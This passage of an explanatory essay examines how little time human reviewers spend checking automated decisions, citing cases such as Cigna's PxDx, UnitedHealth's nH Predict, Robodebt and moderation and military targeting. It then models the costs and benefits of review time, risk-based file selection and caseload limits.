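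Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete", and that PxDx doesn't prevent anyone from receiving care, because the review happens afterwards. In a *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court document in which both sides of a lawsuit set out their cases, Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. It says its doctors review the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim. That list doesn't mention the patient's medical record, which would be the equivalent of the bank statement. In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm".

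Before PxDx, Cigna had paid some of these claims without careful review. Alan Muney, who led the team that created PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing small claims cost more than paying them. Former executives said that processing a denial in the usual way could cost a few hundred dollars. When Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list in 2014, it estimated that it would refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million in medical costs, or around $135 per refusal. If each refusal had required a $200 review, the reviews would have cost more than the refusals saved. The cost of review had protected patients with such claims from refusals, including justified ones, and PxDx removed that protection.

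Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal. One who did, a physician named Nick van Terheyden, waited seven months for an outside reviewer to decide that a $350 blood test had been necessary.

The court hasn't decided whether Cigna's reviews were adequate. It dismissed one of the three claims and let the other two proceed for some of the plaintiffs. In their August *Joint Stipulation* (2026), the parties proposed that the plaintiffs file their arguments for a class action by 29 October and that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027.

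Cigna also set times for requests that its doctors reviewed before treatment. According to a ProPublica article republished by PNHP, a doctors' organisation, dashboards from early 2022 gave a "handle time" of four minutes for these requests. Cigna said this was the average time its doctors took. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, and others said it was the maximum time they should take. Doctors could spend 20 minutes on a hard case if four minutes were an average, but not if it were a maximum.

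### UnitedHealth and nH Predict

UnitedHealth Group owns both UnitedHealthcare and naviHealth, a company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital. naviHealth uses a tool called nH Predict to estimate, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing facility. A lawsuit filed in November 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors to refuse coverage to patients with Medicare Advantage plans, which are private versions of the US public health insurance for older people.

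UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies this. It says naviHealth has about 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, who can approve care but can't deny it. If they are unsure, they refer the case to one of about 122 doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

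This design is sensible because it reserves the most expensive staff for the decisions that can hurt a patient. But even by UnitedHealth's account, the tool can influence when a patient faces a possible denial, because coordinators use it to help choose the date for reviewing whether a stay should continue.

Potter (2026), in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, repeats earlier reporting, based on internal documents, that naviHealth set those coordinators a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the days the tool projected. Staff who missed it reportedly risked discipline. If that is right, the target was worse than an ordinary output target, which makes reviewers hurry, because it measured agreement with the tool and so counted every override against them.

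The court hasn't decided whether any of this happened. It dismissed most of the claims in February 2025 because federal law overrides them, but let two contract claims continue. These depend on whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and doctors would make the decisions. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (March 2026) requires the company to hand over documents about how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the staff who made recommendations, and about the savings it expected. It does not yet decide whether nH Predict made coverage decisions. In May, the court reset the deadlines for evidence and class certification (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026), and by August the two sides were arguing over a late defence about damages (*Plaintiffs’ Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026).

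According to Potter, the "90% error rate" often quoted for nH Predict comes from the lawsuit, which alleges that about 90% of the denials patients appealed were reversed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. That would be two appeals out of 1,000 denials, so the figure gives almost no information about the other 998.

Better figures come from the US health department's inspector general. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers requests for admission to nursing facilities in June 2024. Patients and their doctors appealed 18% of the denials, and insurers reversed 95% of those. For naviHealth's denials, the figure was 97%. If each reversal means that the denial was wrong, at least 17 of every 100 denials were wrong, and the true number could be much higher, because nobody knows how many of the 82 without an appeal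 were right. (Some reversals may have happened because the appeal included new information.)

We can't conclude from these figures that nH Predict caused the denials. According to UnitedHealth, coordinators stopped using it for admission requests in May 2023, a year before the denials. If that is true, people made these decisions without the tool, and the reversals raise doubts about the quality of ordinary human review.

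The Senate's staff report also gives reasons to scrutinise labour-saving tools. UnitedHealthcare denied 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022. According to minutes from 2021, one tool shortened each review by six to ten minutes, and testing of another led to faster reviews and more denials. But the minutes attribute the extra denials to evidence the original reviewers had missed, so some may have been correct. In a July 2026 letter to UnitedHealthcare, two senators on the Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) acknowledged that the insurers say humans must issue all final denials. They wrote only that employees "may have been pressured" to follow the machine's recommendations.

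### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used fixed rules rather than machine learning to find people who had supposedly been overpaid benefits. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spreads a person's yearly income evenly over the year. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 from July to December, then loses their job and claims benefits from January to June. Averaging gives them A$1,000 in each of the year's 26 fortnights, so they appear to have hidden A$1,000 a fortnight while on benefits. This resembles the benefits agency's back-pay mistake.

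In July 2023, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme found that averaging, as the scheme used it, didn't produce accurate results. According to InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023), the government had wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, or almost A$2,000 each on average.

Accounts differ on how much human review the robodebt scheme involved. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful robodebt findings laid bare* describes a decision to remove people from the process so that the department could raise as many debts in a week as it usually did in a year. The commissioner considered this a key factor in the harm. But Services Australia, the agency responsible for benefit payments, lists four versions of the scheme, the first of which was called the "PAYG Manual Intervention Process". BTW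 Media reports that the online version began in 2016 and that later versions involved more staff. "Fully automated" therefore describes the 2016 version better than the scheme as a whole.

Extra staff would still have needed to check what each person had earned in each fortnight instead of applying the same averaging rule. Under Robodebt, the people accused of owing money had to do much of that work themselves, by finding old payslips or asking former employers for records. If they didn't, the system could use the average. Their unpaid work was part of the reason the department's labour costs fell.

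Robodebt began as a budget measure, and the people who approve such measures depend on what officials tell them. The National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) found that two of the six people referred to it over the scheme had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had intentionally misled officers of another department in 2015 while the proposal for Cabinet was being prepared. The commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct.

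### Content moderators and military targets

Social media companies also pay people to judge large numbers of cases. In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020), Paul Barrett of New York University reported that about 15,000 moderators, most employed by outside firms, reviewed some three million posts a day for Facebook. Even if all of them had worked every day, each would have had 200 posts a day, or under two minutes per post in a six-hour day. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had acknowledged that moderators made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. Two minutes is enough for an obviously violent photo, but may be far too little for a joke in a dialect the moderator doesn't speak. Barrett recommended that Facebook employ its moderators directly and double their number.

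In war, the pressure to shorten review comes more from the pace of operations than from staff costs. Newsweek reported in November 2026 that Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, had helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began in February. That is about one target every 86 seconds, but this average doesn't show how long anyone spent checking each one. Nine people working at any one time could have spent 12 minutes on every target, though a proper check may take far longer.

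One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India reported in September that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. If the intelligence was outdated, a reviewer would have needed recent information about the building as well as more time.

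### When a brief review is enough

Careful review isn't always worth the money. A careful officer costs €8 per file, catches 60% of wrong recommendations and wrongly changes 2% of right ones. If *p* is the chance that a recommendation is wrong and *H* is the harm of an error in euros, reading the file is worthwhile when:

*H* × (0.6*p* − 0.02(1 − *p*)) > 8

| Chance that the recommendation is wrong | Careful reading is worthwhile if an error costs more than |
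|---|---|
| 15% | €110 |
| 5% | €727 |
| 2.5% | No amount, because officers would add more errors than they removed |

At 2.5%, the agency would do better to accept the recommendations and check a sample, or to find out why its officers change correct ones.

Brief review also makes sense when errors do little harm. If the system decides which applicants receive a text message about missing documents, a mistake might cause one unnecessary phone call, which isn't worth 12 minutes of review to prevent. Longer review is easier to justify for a stay in a nursing facility. The average Medicare payment for one was $16,000 in 2023, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, so a few more minutes of a doctor's time would add very little to the cost.

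An organisation should be more careful about using people's ability to appeal to justify brief review. Most people don't appeal, even when a place in a nursing facility is at stake. Errors are easier to reverse when the organisation looks for them itself.

### Choosing which files experts read

Under risk-based selection, experts spend their time on the cases where errors are most likely or most harmful. The benefits agency could have careful officers read only the day's 300 recommended refusals. If they catch and spoil the same shares of refusals and grants, the results would be:

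| Files that careful officers read | Cost | Wrong refusals left | Wrong grants left | All errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| All 1,000 | €8,000 | 23.5 | 15.5 | 39 |
| The 300 refusals | €2,400 | 10 | 30.5 | 40.5 |

Reading only the refusals costs less than a third as much as reading every decision. It leaves slightly more errors overall but less than half as many wrong refusals, mainly because officers can no longer turn correct grants into refusals. The agency would pay for more wrong grants, and would have to decide whether to demand the money back from people who had done nothing wrong.

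It could also select files by confidence score. Suppose again that 200 recommendations have low scores and contain 30 of the 50 errors. If officers read only those, they would correct 18 errors and introduce about three, leaving about 35 at a cost of €1,600. Reading the other 800 would cost another €6,400 and add about four errors overall, because officers would correct 12 and introduce about 16.

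Since errors like the back-pay refusal may have high scores, the agency could also review 50 random files a day from the high-scoring group, at a cost of €400. About one file a day would contain an error, so within a month officers would have around 25 examples of errors in high-scoring files. If back pay kept appearing, the technician could send officers every refusal that involves a single large deposit.

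Reviewing only selected files can also create a legal problem, because data protection law may treat decisions on the unread files as solely automated. An agency might be tempted to have someone click through those files, but it would then spend money on staff time without getting any more judgment.

### Minimum times, caseload limits and budgets

A minimum review time is the most direct remedy for reviews that last seconds. It could also deter denials that are profitable only because the review costs almost nothing, as with Cigna's denials of a nerve test. California's SB 1120 requires a competent clinician to determine medical necessity but doesn't specify how long the clinician must spend.

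An officer can meet a fixed minimum review time by leaving a file open without reading it. A fixed minimum also wastes time on simple cases. The agency could instead treat a very short review as a warning sign. If an officer confirms a refusal in under two minutes, a second officer could read the file before the letter goes out. Some of those refusals would be obviously correct, so the second reading would be quick too.

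Caseload limits are harder to evade because they remove the reason to hurry. At 12 minutes a file and six hours of reading a day, the limit would be 30 files per officer. But if the agency kept 25 officers and tried to have them read everything, they would finish 750 files a day, and 5,000 applicants would be waiting after 20 working days. Waiting for a decision can leave an applicant unable to pay the rent, just as a wrong refusal can. The limit would work much better with risk-based selection, since ten officers could read all 300 refusals and the other 15 could handle hardship claims and phone applicants.

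An outsider can check whether a caseload is plausible without seeing the files. The average time available per case is the number of reviewers multiplied by their daily reading time, divided by the number of cases per day. Five officers who each read for six hours have 1.8 minutes for each of 1,000 files, whatever the agency's policy on careful review. The two senators asked UnitedHealthcare for most of these numbers, including how many reviewers were employees, contractors and doctors, and any regulator could do the same.

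The agency could also tie its review budget to test results. A manager who wants to cut reading time from 12 minutes to eight would first try it with some officers and measure their catch rate and false-override rate. If neither rate got worse, the agency could adopt the shorter time and save about €2,700 a day. If the catch rate fell below the agreed minimum, the manager would have to restore the time or automate fewer decisions. With 750 seeded errors, the margin of error on the catch rate is about 3.5 percentage points, so the agency would notice a fall from 60% to 50% but could miss a fall to 58%.

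This arrangement gives managers a reason to make the tests easy. Someone outside the manager's team should choose the seeded errors, and the money for testing should come from a separate budget, so that a manager can't save on review by cancelling the test. Before buying the system, the agency should also add the full cost of review to its price. If the system saves money only when officers spend 90 seconds on a file, the agency needs to know that before it promises applicants that a person will check their case.
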